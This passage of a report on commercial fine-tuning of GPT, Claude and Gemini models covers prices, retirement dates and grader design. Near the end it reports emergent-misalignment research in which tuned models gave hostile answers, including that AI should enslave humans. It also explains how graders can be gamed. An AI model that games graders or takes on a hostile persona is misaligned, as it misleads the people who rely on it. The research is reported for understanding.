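For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires. Microsoft's June schedule listed October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, the same day OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down in January. Unless Microsoft has changed the date since June, customers who first learned of the shutdown from OpenAI's notice were already too late to start tuning GPT-4.1 at Microsoft.

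"Existing customer" may also refer to a single Azure subscription rather than a whole company. For deprecated base models, Microsoft checks whether the particular subscription has ever deployed that version, so a new subscription in the same company doesn't qualify. If Microsoft applies the same test to training, a company's support department might not qualify just because its research department once used GPT-4.1 under a different subscription.

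### GPT-5, by invitation

Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which OpenAI never put on its public list. Microsoft listed support for it in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and moved it from preview to what it calls gated general availability in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Customers need approval to use it, and those who are approved get the service guarantees that Microsoft gives for finished products.

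Microsoft's instructions for getting access differ. The May post tells customers to request it through the model catalog, while Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, as of June, says access is "by invitation only" and sends them to their Microsoft account team. Most small companies have no account team, so they probably have little chance of access.

An invited pump maker would work roughly like this:

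1. **Prepare the cases.** Each training example ends with the customer's message and has an extra field for the grader, such as the fault the technician eventually found. Microsoft requires a second set of examples for checking progress.
2. **Choose a grader.** It can be a simple text comparison that returns 0 or 1, a measure of similarity, a language model with instructions, or a short Python program that has two minutes to run and no network access. Customers can combine several in a formula, for instance the average of a score for the diagnosis and a score for the wording.
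3. **Train and watch the scores.** The job pauses when training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can use the latest saved version, or resume and pay without any further limit.

If the grader only checks whether the reply contains the name of the right fault, a reply that lists every fault in the manual gets full marks. Microsoft warns that the model may be exploiting the grader when scores on the two sets diverge, but listing every fault would raise both scores together, so somebody has to read the replies.

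The $5,000 at which training pauses equals the whole fixed cost assumed in the worked example, including people's time. Spending that much makes sense for a company with a hard diagnostic problem and many verified cases. The method would be an expensive way to get a consistent tone, because the customer would need a grader that recognises the right tone.

GPT-5 is also an old model, which OpenAI will remove from its own API on December 11, 2026. Microsoft's June schedule lists February 6, 2027 as the base model's retirement date but gives no end date for tuned versions. Tuned versions of six other models can run for a year after their base models retire, so tuned GPT-5 may get a similar extension, but a company should have the date in writing before it pays for training.

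### Leaving a tuned GPT-4.1 by January 14

A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI has about six weeks from early December to move to another model. It can't take the weights with it, only its training file and any records it kept of the model's behaviour.

The company has only until January 14 to send the tuned model several hundred real questions and save the answers, which will show what any replacement has to match. It should check OpenAI's terms before using the answers to train another company's model. Any tests in Evals, OpenAI's testing tool, also need to move, because OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on November 30 and points customers to Promptfoo. OpenAI's store of reusable prompts was due to close the same day.

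OpenAI recommends **rebuilding the tuned model as a prompt** for GPT-6 Luna. The customer writes down the rules the tuned model had learned, adds a selection of good examples, and caches both. For the pump maker, 200 tickets come to 80,000 tokens, so the prompt can also include the instructions and stay below 100,000.

| Set-up, with a 2,000-token question and a 500-token answer | Cost of 1,000 requests |
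|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4o at its 2024 launch price, no examples in the prompt | $15.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna with 200 cached tickets | $1.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with 200 cached tickets | $17.00 |

These figures leave out cache writes and reasoning tokens. OpenAI's cost argument holds up well if the small model can do the job. If it can't, the company can use the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol for about what the tuned model used to cost. Prompting tends to work better on larger models, as the experiments with invented grammars found, so a disappointing result on Luna isn't a reason to give up on prompts.

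The company should choose varied tickets, because two hundred replies about worn seals would teach the model little about warranty disputes. It should then run its held-out questions through the old and new set-ups and have a technician compare the answers without knowing which set-up produced them. If the prompt's answers are worse mainly in judgement, retrieving the ten most similar past tickets for each question may work better than a fixed selection.

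A company can move its GPT-4.1 fine-tuning to Microsoft only if it already counts as an existing customer there. It uploads the same training file and tunes again, and davevoutila says its OpenAI code will work. The company has to repeat its tests because a separate training run won't produce an identical model. The move gives it until October 2027, when it has to move again.

The company can use its tickets to **tune another model**, either one of the smaller Gemini models that Google still lets customers tune or an open-weight model. This is the most work, because the base model changes as well as the fine-tuned weights. A file of 3,000 checked tickets is still useful.

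I expect the prompt to work better for the pump maker. The customer with the character has a harder choice. If 100 sample replies in a prompt don't keep the personality consistent, retraining is the only lasting option, and the customer can choose the model's retirement date only if it is open-weight.

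## Anthropic and Claude 3 Haiku

Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, while OpenAI's could choose among more than half a dozen before the closures began. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family released in March 2024. Customers could tune it only on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several developers, and only in AWS's Oregon region.

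In early 2024, a team of AWS experts started fine-tuning Claude models for individual customers, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS released a preview of fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku on July 10, 2024, to customers who asked for access, and made it generally available on November 1. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Claude 3 Haiku as the company's cheapest model "from the last generation".

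### Training on Bedrock

AWS accepted between 32 and 10,000 examples, each shorter than 32,000 tokens. The pump maker's 3,000 tickets would have fitted easily, even with a few retrieved pages of the manual in each one. The whole manual is more than three times the limit for a single example.

AWS suggested cleaning the data by having a larger Claude model judge each example and throw out the bad ones. That would cost far less than the 100 hours of technicians' time in the worked example. But a model given only the ticket can't detect that the pump came back a week later with the same fault.

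In December 2024 Anthropic added a second route, distillation, also in preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger and newer model, wrote the training answers. Anthropic promised accuracy close to Sonnet's on specific tasks, at Haiku's price. The accuracy is plausible for a narrow task, but the price is hard to reconcile with AWS's terms for running customised models.

### The published tests

The most detailed test is in *Best practices and lessons for fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku* (2024), a post by AWS staff that HKU SPACE AI Hub copied to its site. They used TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and the text around them, with 10,000 examples for training and 3,572 for testing. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

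| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, tuned | 91.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untuned | 83.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, untuned | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, untuned | 73.2 |

So a small tuned model beat a larger, newer one that had only a prompt. Some of that lead comes from the way F1 works:

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. One test question asks how a company adopted an accounting rule. The reference answer is "the modified retrospective method", and the tuned model gave those four words. The untuned Haiku wrote a 16-word sentence ending in the same four. That sentence has a precision of 4/16 and a recall of 1, so it scores 40 even though it is correct.

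Among other things, tuning shortened Haiku's answers, from an average of 34 tokens to 22 on part of the test. Telling the untuned models to answer in as few words as possible, and giving them some sample answers, might have closed part of the gap. The AWS staff did find that sample answers in the prompt helped both base and tuned models. The scores alone don't show how much of the 18-point gain came from better reading of tables and how much from brevity.

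The 3,572 test examples probably came from the dataset's separate test portion, which is the same size. However, the AWS staff describe picking test examples at random from whatever the training sample left over. The data contains tables in several formats, such as HTML and JSON, and 3,572 is exactly four times the 893 questions in the HTML part of the test, so each question probably appears four times. If the staff drew test examples from the whole dataset, some test questions would also have appeared in training with the table in another format, which would inflate the tuned model's score.

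In its own test, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate internet forum comments by spotting insults, threats and explicit content. *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that accuracy rose from 81.5 to 99.6 percent and tokens per query fell by 85 percent. Fine-tuning is best suited to tasks like this, with a fixed set of labels and many short requests.

One early customer, SK Telecom, reported a 73 percent increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses. It didn't give the starting level or say whether it had tried a better prompt first.

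All these numbers come from companies that were selling the service or had bought it, but they are consistent with the independent experiments, in which fine-tuning taught labels and formats well. Neither vendor test required the model to remember a company's facts, since each TAT-QA question had its table in the prompt.

AWS staff rated fine-tuning's chance of success "very high" for teaching a format or tone and "high" for a new skill, such as classifying support tickets. For new knowledge, such as an organisation's acronyms, they rated fine-tuning "low" and prompting with retrieval "medium". Yet the launch announcements from both Anthropic and AWS advertised fine-tuning as a way of "encoding company and domain knowledge".

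AWS even used new facts in its launch demonstration. The sample training data included a question about whether Claude 3.5 was available in Bedrock, and the presenter then asked the tuned model nearly the same question. It answered yes but garbled the rest of the memorised sentence, writing "you can demonstrate exceptional capabilities". Wu and colleagues found that a correct answer to a repeated training question proves little.

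### Paying by the hour

Customers paid for untuned Claude 3 Haiku by the token. To use a tuned version, they first had to buy what AWS calls provisioned throughput, which is capacity reserved for one customer and billed for every hour it is on, even if no requests arrive. This is probably because thousands of customers can share the machines that run an untuned model, while a private copy sits idle between one customer's requests.

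AWS Marketplace's *Claude 3 Haiku (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* gives the prices. The last column assumes the pump maker's 100 questions a day.

| Commitment | Price per hour | Price for 30 days | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $132 | $95,040 | $31.68 |
| One month | $120 | $86,400 | $28.80 |
| Six months | $66 | $47,520 | $15.84 |

These prices are for the smallest purchase, and storing the tuned model cost another $20 a month. Reserved capacity cost 50 percent more for the tuned model than for the untuned one, the same markup Google charges on tokens.

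At $12 per million tokens, training for four passes over the 3,000 tickets would have cost about $58, less than running the fine-tuned model for half an hour.

The untuned model cost 25 cents per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, and the whole manual fit in its 200,000-token window. Without caching, a question with the full manual in the prompt cost 2.6 cents, which came to about $78 a month for the pump maker. At the six-month rate, a tuned model would have broken even with that prompt at roughly 2,500 questions an hour around the clock, if the reserved capacity could handle that many.

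A company with few requests could have reduced the bill by collecting each day's questions and buying one hour of capacity, without a commitment, to answer them. This would still have cost $3,960 a month, about 50 times as much as the long prompt, and customers would have waited up to a day for a reply.

AWS later introduced pay-per-use for customised models, which would have removed the problem, but AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* lists no Claude model as eligible. It lists four of Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.3. Fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku therefore made sense mainly for companies like SK Telecom, with enough calls to keep a reserved machine busy.

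### The retirement, from March to September 2026

AWS moved Claude 3 Haiku to "legacy" status in Oregon on March 10, 2026, six months before the model was retired. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* bars new tuning jobs on legacy models, so customers could no longer start them, just over 16 months after the tuning service became generally available. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku among the tunable models.

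Legacy status also blocks new purchases of reserved capacity. Customers who already had capacity running could keep it, but a company that had been buying an hour a day could no longer do so. To keep using its tuned model until the end, it would have had to run the capacity continuously from March 10, at $3,168 a day, or about $583,000 over the six months. AWS warned that Anthropic could raise prices for the last three months.

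Claude 3 Haiku reached its end of life on Bedrock in most regions, including Oregon, on September 10, 2026, and requests there now fail, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. A customer who tuned the model on the first day of general availability got at most 22 months of use, about as long as OpenAI's customers will get from a tuned GPT-4.1. The untuned model lasted until November in six other regions, including Seoul, Zurich and Canada, but that didn't help customers whose tuned copies were in Oregon.

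Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits to preserving the weights of past models and says the company hopes to make the models publicly available again some day. It gives no date for that, so a business can't plan on having them back.

### Whether any Claude model can still be tuned

No Claude model is now publicly available for fine-tuning. Claude 3 Haiku was the only Anthropic model on Bedrock's list for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement fine-tuning, AWS lists only an Amazon model, an open-weight OpenAI model and a Qwen model. Anthropic's *Glossary* says the Claude API doesn't offer fine-tuning either.

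Private fine-tuning agreements may exist. Anthropic invites customers to ask their contact at the company, and under its *Service Specific Terms* it "may offer" fine-tuning and treats the customer's training data as the customer's own content. But Anthropic doesn't publish which models it would fine-tune, the price, the minimum contract size or the name of any customer. The pump maker can email Anthropic to ask, but its plans shouldn't depend on the answer.

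Anthropic hasn't given a public reason for not opening its newer models to tuning. Its closest statement is a general caution in its glossary that tuning can affect a model's performance and biases. In 2024 it assured customers that its technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, so it was aware that tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The high price of reserved capacity may also have kept demand low, but neither company has published figures.

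### What Anthropic offers for private knowledge

All the methods Anthropic now offers the general public for using private knowledge supply it through the context window. The simplest is to put the whole manual in a cached prompt, which is steeply discounted each time the cache is reused.

For larger collections, Anthropic describes two kinds of **search**, ordinary retrieval and a version that Claude runs itself through a function the developer provides.

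**Connectors** give a model access to information that changes too often to keep in a document. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to databases and other software. The Claude API can call an MCP server directly, so the developer doesn't have to write a client, though Anthropic still labels this feature a beta. If a customer asks whether a replacement seal is in stock, which fine-tuning could not teach a model, the pump maker's model could look it up in the parts database.

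Skills come closest to what companies wanted from a tuned model. A skill is a folder of written instructions and, if needed, sample documents and small programs. Claude starts with only the name and a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a request seems to call for it, so a company can have dozens of skills without filling the context window.

The pump maker could write one for warranty claims:

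1. The description tells Claude to use the skill whenever a customer asks for a free repair or replacement.
2. The instructions set out the rules, including the unwritten ones that the technicians can put into words.
3. Ten past replies show the right tone, five that accept a claim and five that refuse one.
4. A short program works out from the serial number whether the pump is still under warranty.

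The program calculates the dates exactly, which training can't guarantee. The second step is the weak point, because technicians often can't say why they suspect a particular fault, and a skill can hold only what somebody has written down or shown in an example. Claude can also fail to open the right skill, so the company should test with customers' real wording, including messages that don't use the word "warranty".

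Companies that don't want to build this themselves may be able to hire Anthropic's engineers. In May, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a joint venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to build custom systems around Claude for mid-sized companies. It describes using Claude in a company's operations but doesn't include tuning the model.

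None of these options protects a company from losing its base model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and its promise not to retire Claude Haiku 4.5 ended on October 15, 2026. But a company that loses its model still has its manual, search index and skills, and can use them with Haiku 5.5 right away. It then has to rerun its tests, because the new model may follow the same warranty instructions differently.

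## Google keeps fine-tuning open for smaller Gemini models

Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash to its fine-tuning service on November 20, 2026, less than seven weeks before OpenAI stops taking training jobs from its last customers. The service runs on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Google called Vertex AI until April. Customers can tune four current models there without asking for approval, all from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

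### Which models customers can tune

The dates below are in 2026. The entries come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), except the one on reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which comes from Google Cloud's guide to that method.

| Model | General release | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 7 | Preview May 20, general availability October 19 | Preview |
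| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | Preview June 22, general availability October 19 | Preview from June 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | October 19 | Not announced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | November 20 | Not announced |

Google did not offer tuning for Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash. It has announced no tuning for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is still in preview, or for any of the four Gemini 4 models it released between October 13 and November 18. One of those is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google built for speed and everyday work. When Google has offered tuning, it has started between 13 days and 13 weeks after a model's release, so it is hard to predict from past releases whether or when Hydrogen will get it.

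Every method trains an adapter, so Google can run tuned models on the machines that already serve the base model. That is probably why it can bill for them by the token, whereas AWS rented out a block of capacity by the hour for a tuned Claude 3 Haiku.

Since November 2, customers have been able to copy a tuned Gemini 3 model to Google's global endpoint, where Google's price list has no surcharge for tuned models. If Google bills the copied models that way, tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash on the pump manual would save the 1.5 cents per request that the cached manual costs, and would recover a fixed cost of $5,000 after 333,000 requests. Recovering it takes 404,000 requests if both models run in a US or European region, where the tuned one costs 1.5 times as much as the untuned one.

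### Supervised and preference tuning

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends providing at least 100 to 500 examples and using the default settings for the first job. The service sets the number of epochs based on the dataset's size.

The training uses only the model's final answers, not its reasoning. For its 2.5 models, Google Cloud therefore suggested turning reasoning off, or to its lowest level, when a tuned model does the task it was trained for. This could save more money than leaving out the manual does. Suppose Gemini 3.5 Flash uses 2,000 reasoning tokens to answer a customer with the cached manual in its prompt, and a tuned version answers just as well without the reasoning or the manual. At regional prices, the cost per request drops from 4.5 cents to 1.2 cents, and tuning breaks even after 155,000 requests instead of 404,000. But reasoning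 helps most with hard diagnoses, so the company would have to test carefully whether the tuned version does answer as well.

Controlled generation, a feature that forces a model's output into a fixed structure, can also lower the quality of a tuned model's output. Google Cloud listed this as a known issue in December 2025, explaining that the service doesn't apply controlled generation during training. It advised relying on the tuned model to produce the structure unaided. A company that only wants valid output in a fixed structure should try controlled generation on the base model first, since that needs no training.

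Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer in each pair more probable. It suits qualities that people recognise but can't easily define. The pump maker would get such pairs without separate labelling if its technicians corrected drafts before sending them, because each correction leaves a rejected draft and an approved reply. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends one or two epochs of supervised training on the approved replies first, then preference tuning the resulting model. Google bills the prompt twice, once for each answer, so a 150-token question with two 250-token replies counts as 800 training tokens.

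### Reinforcement fine-tuning, step by step

Suppose the pump maker wants to sort incoming tickets into 12 fault categories, so that each reaches the right technician. Most are easy to sort. The hard ones describe a symptom with several possible causes, and the technician finds the real cause only after opening the pump. The company collects 200 hard tickets from the past and labels each with the fault the technician found. Google Cloud says datasets for this method usually contain dozens to a few hundred prompts.

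1. **Sample.** The model reads a ticket and writes several complete attempts, each with its own reasoning and a final category. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* uses 16 attempts per prompt.
2. **Score.** A grader, which Google calls a reward function, gives each attempt a number from −1 to 1.
3. **Update the adapter.** Training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.
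4. **Repeat.** The changed model writes new attempts at the same tickets, for as many epochs as the customer has set.

Google describes the third step as a policy gradient method but gives no formula for it. A common simple version is

change in adapter = learning rate × average over attempts of (rₖ − r̄) × ∇ log p(aₖ | x)

where x is the ticket, aₖ is one attempt, rₖ is its score and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at that ticket. The last term, ∇ log p, is the direction in which the adapter's weights would have to move to make that attempt more probable.

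Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a ticket name the right fault and score 1, and the other 12 score −1. The average is −0.5, so each right attempt gets a push of +1.5 and each wrong one a push of −0.5. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and every push is zero. The model therefore learns only from tickets it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

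The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If the model has a 5 percent chance of finding the fault on each attempt, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 56 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), compared with 19 percent for 4 attempts. When the model almost never succeeds, Google's service lets the customer run supervised fine-tuning first and then continue training the resulting model with reinforcement.

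Each attempt includes the reasoning, so training strengthens reasoning that led to the right fault without the company having to write it down. This is the main attraction for the pump maker, since its technicians' judgement is mostly unstated. But the model has to come up with the useful reasoning on its own at least sometimes. It is unlikely to work out that one batch of seals was defective if neither the ticket nor the prompt mentions the batch.

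With 200 tickets, 16 attempts per ticket in each epoch, and the 15 epochs of Google's sample job, the model writes 48,000 attempts. The sample job uses 32 prompts per update, or about 94 updates in total, and saves a usable copy of the model after every fifth update. Google says jobs take hours to days. If the job is billed at the $10 per million tokens that Google charges for supervised training of Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would cost $480 at 1,000 tokens per attempt. The sample job allows up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, which would raise the bill to about $15,700. The length of the attempts is therefore worth watching as closely as the scores, and Google's monitoring page charts both.

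### The four kinds of grader

| Grader | How it scores an attempt | A use for the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Compares the answer, or a part extracted from it, with a reference stored with the prompt | Is this the fault the technician found? |
| Gemini-based autorater | A Gemini model applies written criteria and returns a score or a verdict | Does the note to the technician explain the choice? |
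| Code execution | Google runs the customer's Python function in a sandbox | Does the answer name exactly one category, in the right format? |
| Cloud Run | Google sends the attempt to the customer's own program on its Cloud Run hosting service | Does the parts database list the suggested seal for this pump? |

Customers can combine up to 16 graders, and the weight they give each one deserves some thought. For example, two attempts might both use the right format, but one names the right fault and explains it poorly, while the other names the wrong fault with an excellent explanation. The autorater might score the explanations −0.5 and 1, while the graders for the fault and the format each give 1 or −1.

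| Weights for fault, format and explanation | Right fault, poor explanation | Wrong fault, good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With the weights in the lower row, training would teach the model to write persuasive notes about the wrong fault.

String matching can also reward a model for always giving the most common answer. If 60 percent of the tickets are worn seals, a model that always answers "worn seal" averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which may well be better than it did before training. The pump maker can choose a similar number of tickets for each fault, or write a Python grader that gives more credit for rare ones. It should also check the results for each category separately, because the average doesn't show this problem. Since September, Google's console has let customers try out a grader on sample prompts before they pay for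 a job, so the pump maker could check how "worn seal" scores on every ticket.

Reinforcement fine-tuning also accepts images and audio, and on Gemini 3.5 Flash it accepts video. A ticket could therefore include a customer's recording of a rattle. This is promising because technicians diagnose rattles by ear, and few of them could describe the differences in writing.

All of this is excessive for the easy tickets. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification and reserves reinforcement fine-tuning for multi-step reasoning, complicated rules, and tasks with checkable answers. The pump maker could start with supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred correctly labeled ordinary tickets, then use reinforcement fine-tuning on the categories the model still gets wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash may also sort the easy tickets well enough from a one-page description of the 12 categories.

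### Google's advice on when to tune

Google Cloud tells customers to find the best prompt first and to tune only if errors keep recurring. It suggests having at least 100 labelled examples that match real requests in format and context, and checking where the model goes wrong before adding more. It recommends supervised fine-tuning for strict formats, classification, extracting names and other items from text, and producing a particular style or tone. In its December 2025 guide, Google Cloud added to this list behaviour that is hard to put into words, such as a persona. The OpenAI customer with the tuned character needed this kind of behaviour.

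This agrees with the experiments and with what AWS told its Claude customers. But Google Cloud's *Document tuning*, a guide to tuning on PDFs, lists an "internal knowledge base" as the first use. Its example is a sales representative who gets product specifications and prices from old training materials. Facts like these are about the worst thing to put into the weights, because they have to be exactly right and prices change often. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that Google's tuning service taught facts very poorly. The service and the models have changed since, but that result is a good reason to test before believing the example.

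The two kinds of advice are easier to reconcile if the documents stay in the prompt. In Google Cloud's example of tuning for question answering, the prompt contains a passage and a question about it, and the right answer is a phrase copied from the passage. Training teaches the model to find and copy the phrase, while the facts come from the passage. A sales tool could use a model tuned this way and get its knowledge from the current price list, included in every request.

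Google Cloud also said tuning is particularly effective where the language or content of a field "significantly differs" from the model's original training data. This is plausible for language, since a model tuned on 3,000 tickets will better interpret what pump customers mean by "won't suck". But the evidence on teaching models new facts suggests that tuning is not particularly effective for new content.

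### Limits on data and service

For the Gemini 2.5 models, each training example could contain up to 131,072 tokens. A dataset could contain up to 10 million text examples, or 300,000 examples with images or other media, in a file of at most 1 GB. Google Cloud applies the same limits on tokens, text examples and file size to preference tuning.

The pump manual fits into a single example, which it didn't on Bedrock. Including the whole manual with each of the 3,000 tickets would make the examples match the requests the model will get later, but the dataset would be over the size limit. The manual is about 400,000 characters long, so 3,000 copies come to 1.2 GB. At $10 per million tokens, each epoch on Gemini 3.5 Flash would also cost about $3,000. Adding two retrieved pages to each ticket instead would make the dataset about 3.6 million tokens and cost $36 per epoch.

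The service guarantee is less clear. In December 2025 Google Cloud excluded supervised fine-tuning from all of its service level agreements, which promise a certain level of availability. It didn't mention the exclusion when it made tuning of Gemini 3 models generally available in October. Customers have been able to reserve capacity for tuned Gemini 3 models since June, and Google made this option generally available on November 4. Reserved capacity may matter more in daily use than a refund after an outage. A company that builds its support desk on a tuned model should ask Google which guarantee applies.

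Tuned models also lack some features of the base models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer points out that, according to Google's documentation, tuned models from Gemini 3 on don't support batch processing. The customer runs large batches of requests on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so they can retrain on a newer model but can't keep the same workflow.

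Access has also been uneven. While Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in limited preview, a company building a live interview tool asked for access in another forum thread, *Allowlist request*. It had run out of ways to improve its prompt and had its training data ready. The reply was to contact its sales representative, if it had one, or try a different forum. General availability in October removed the need to apply for supervised tuning, but Google still takes requests for access to its Gemini Distillation Service, introduced in May.

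Developers who use the Gemini API, Google's simpler service outside its cloud platform, lost access to tuning earlier. The last model they could tune was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google retired in May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) announced a plan to bring tuning back but gave no date, and directed customers to the cloud platform in the meantime.

### Customers with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro

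Google once let customers tune a model from its stronger line. In December 2025, it listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that June, as available for supervised fine-tuning, with a smaller maximum adapter size than the Flash models of the same generation.

Google first planned to retire the model on June 17, 2026. In the spring, a customer with tuned copies in a live product asked what to move to, since no Gemini 3 model supported supervised tuning yet (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). On Google's original schedule, the only Gemini 3 model open to supervised tuning before the retirement would have been 3.1 Flash-Lite, in a limited preview.

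Google Cloud then moved the retirement of the 2.5 models to October 16. Supervised tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash opened as a preview on June 22, which gave these customers almost four months to retrain. But the tuning became generally available only on October 19, three days after the retirement date, so companies that forbid preview features in live products had no approved replacement in time. New customers had even less time, because Google Cloud blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, one month before it retires.

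Google has been inconsistent about how long the Gemini 2.5 models will remain available. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer quotes a notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October, and gives October 20 as the date in the email. A reply in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, on the Gemini API forum, promised that Google would serve the 2.5 models to existing users "until further notice". *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page on a third-party model-tracking site, lists December 1 as the model's shutdown date on the Gemini API.

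Those statements don't cover what happens to tuned copies on the cloud platform, which a customer asked about in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*. Anyone who depends on a tuned 2.5 Pro should get a date from Google in writing and already be training a replacement.

The replacement will have to be a Flash model, though the loss in quality may be smaller than that suggests. The forum reply describes Gemini 3.5 Flash and even 3.1 Flash-Lite as "of equivalent quality" to the 2.5 models, but another user in the thread flatly disagrees. While the tuned 2.5 Pro is still running, a customer can test this fairly cheaply by training 3.8 Flash on the old dataset and comparing the two models on held-out questions.

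## Why providers withhold fine-tuning of their strongest models

With Gemini 2.5 Pro being retired, customers can't tune a top model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without approval. None of the three has directly explained why. OpenAI blamed falling demand when it closed its tuning service in 2026, but nine months earlier it had left GPT-5 off the public list of models customers could tune, while still selling tuning for GPT-4.1. Anthropic has published only a general caution about performance and bias, and Google lists the models customers may tune without explaining the choice.

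Everything else is inference. The usual candidates are safety, cost and commercial interest, and each fits part of what the companies have done.

### Safety training and the customer's data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer's data is harmless, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports from tests on 150 saved versions of two base models. Stanford HAI, an AI research and policy institute, argued in a January 2024 brief that a public fine-tuning service brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one.

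The risks grow with the model's ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them. Companies now restrict such models before releasing them, so they have reason to worry about anything that loosens those restrictions.

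However, training is only one layer of protection. A hosted model also has filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a customer's tuning doesn't change them. Filters work best against content that is recognisably dangerous, and would have trouble catching a confident, polite but wrong instruction for wiring a pump.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. Nature published the work in January 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers asked for its philosophical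 thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, and here the misalignment spread far beyond the task in the training data. A copy they tuned on secure code didn't show this misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20 percent rate comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is still high for a model that customers talk to all day.

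OpenAI researchers studied the effect while the company was still selling fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. One copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

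They got the same result with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers.

The pump maker's data is uncomfortably similar, since its 3,000 tickets include some wrong diagnoses. But Wang and colleagues found that the damage depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Tickets with mostly correct diagnoses are probably safe in this respect, which is one more reason to clean the data.

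### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal values before and after tuning, using a tool that breaks them into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the tuned copies removed much of the misalignment.

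Their explanation is that the model learned from its original training text how a malicious character talks, and that bad examples in one field make it talk like that character everywhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

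Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a persona. They took 822 real user prompts and measured how far each one lay from the training data inside the untuned model:

distance = 1 − cos(prompt, average training prompt)

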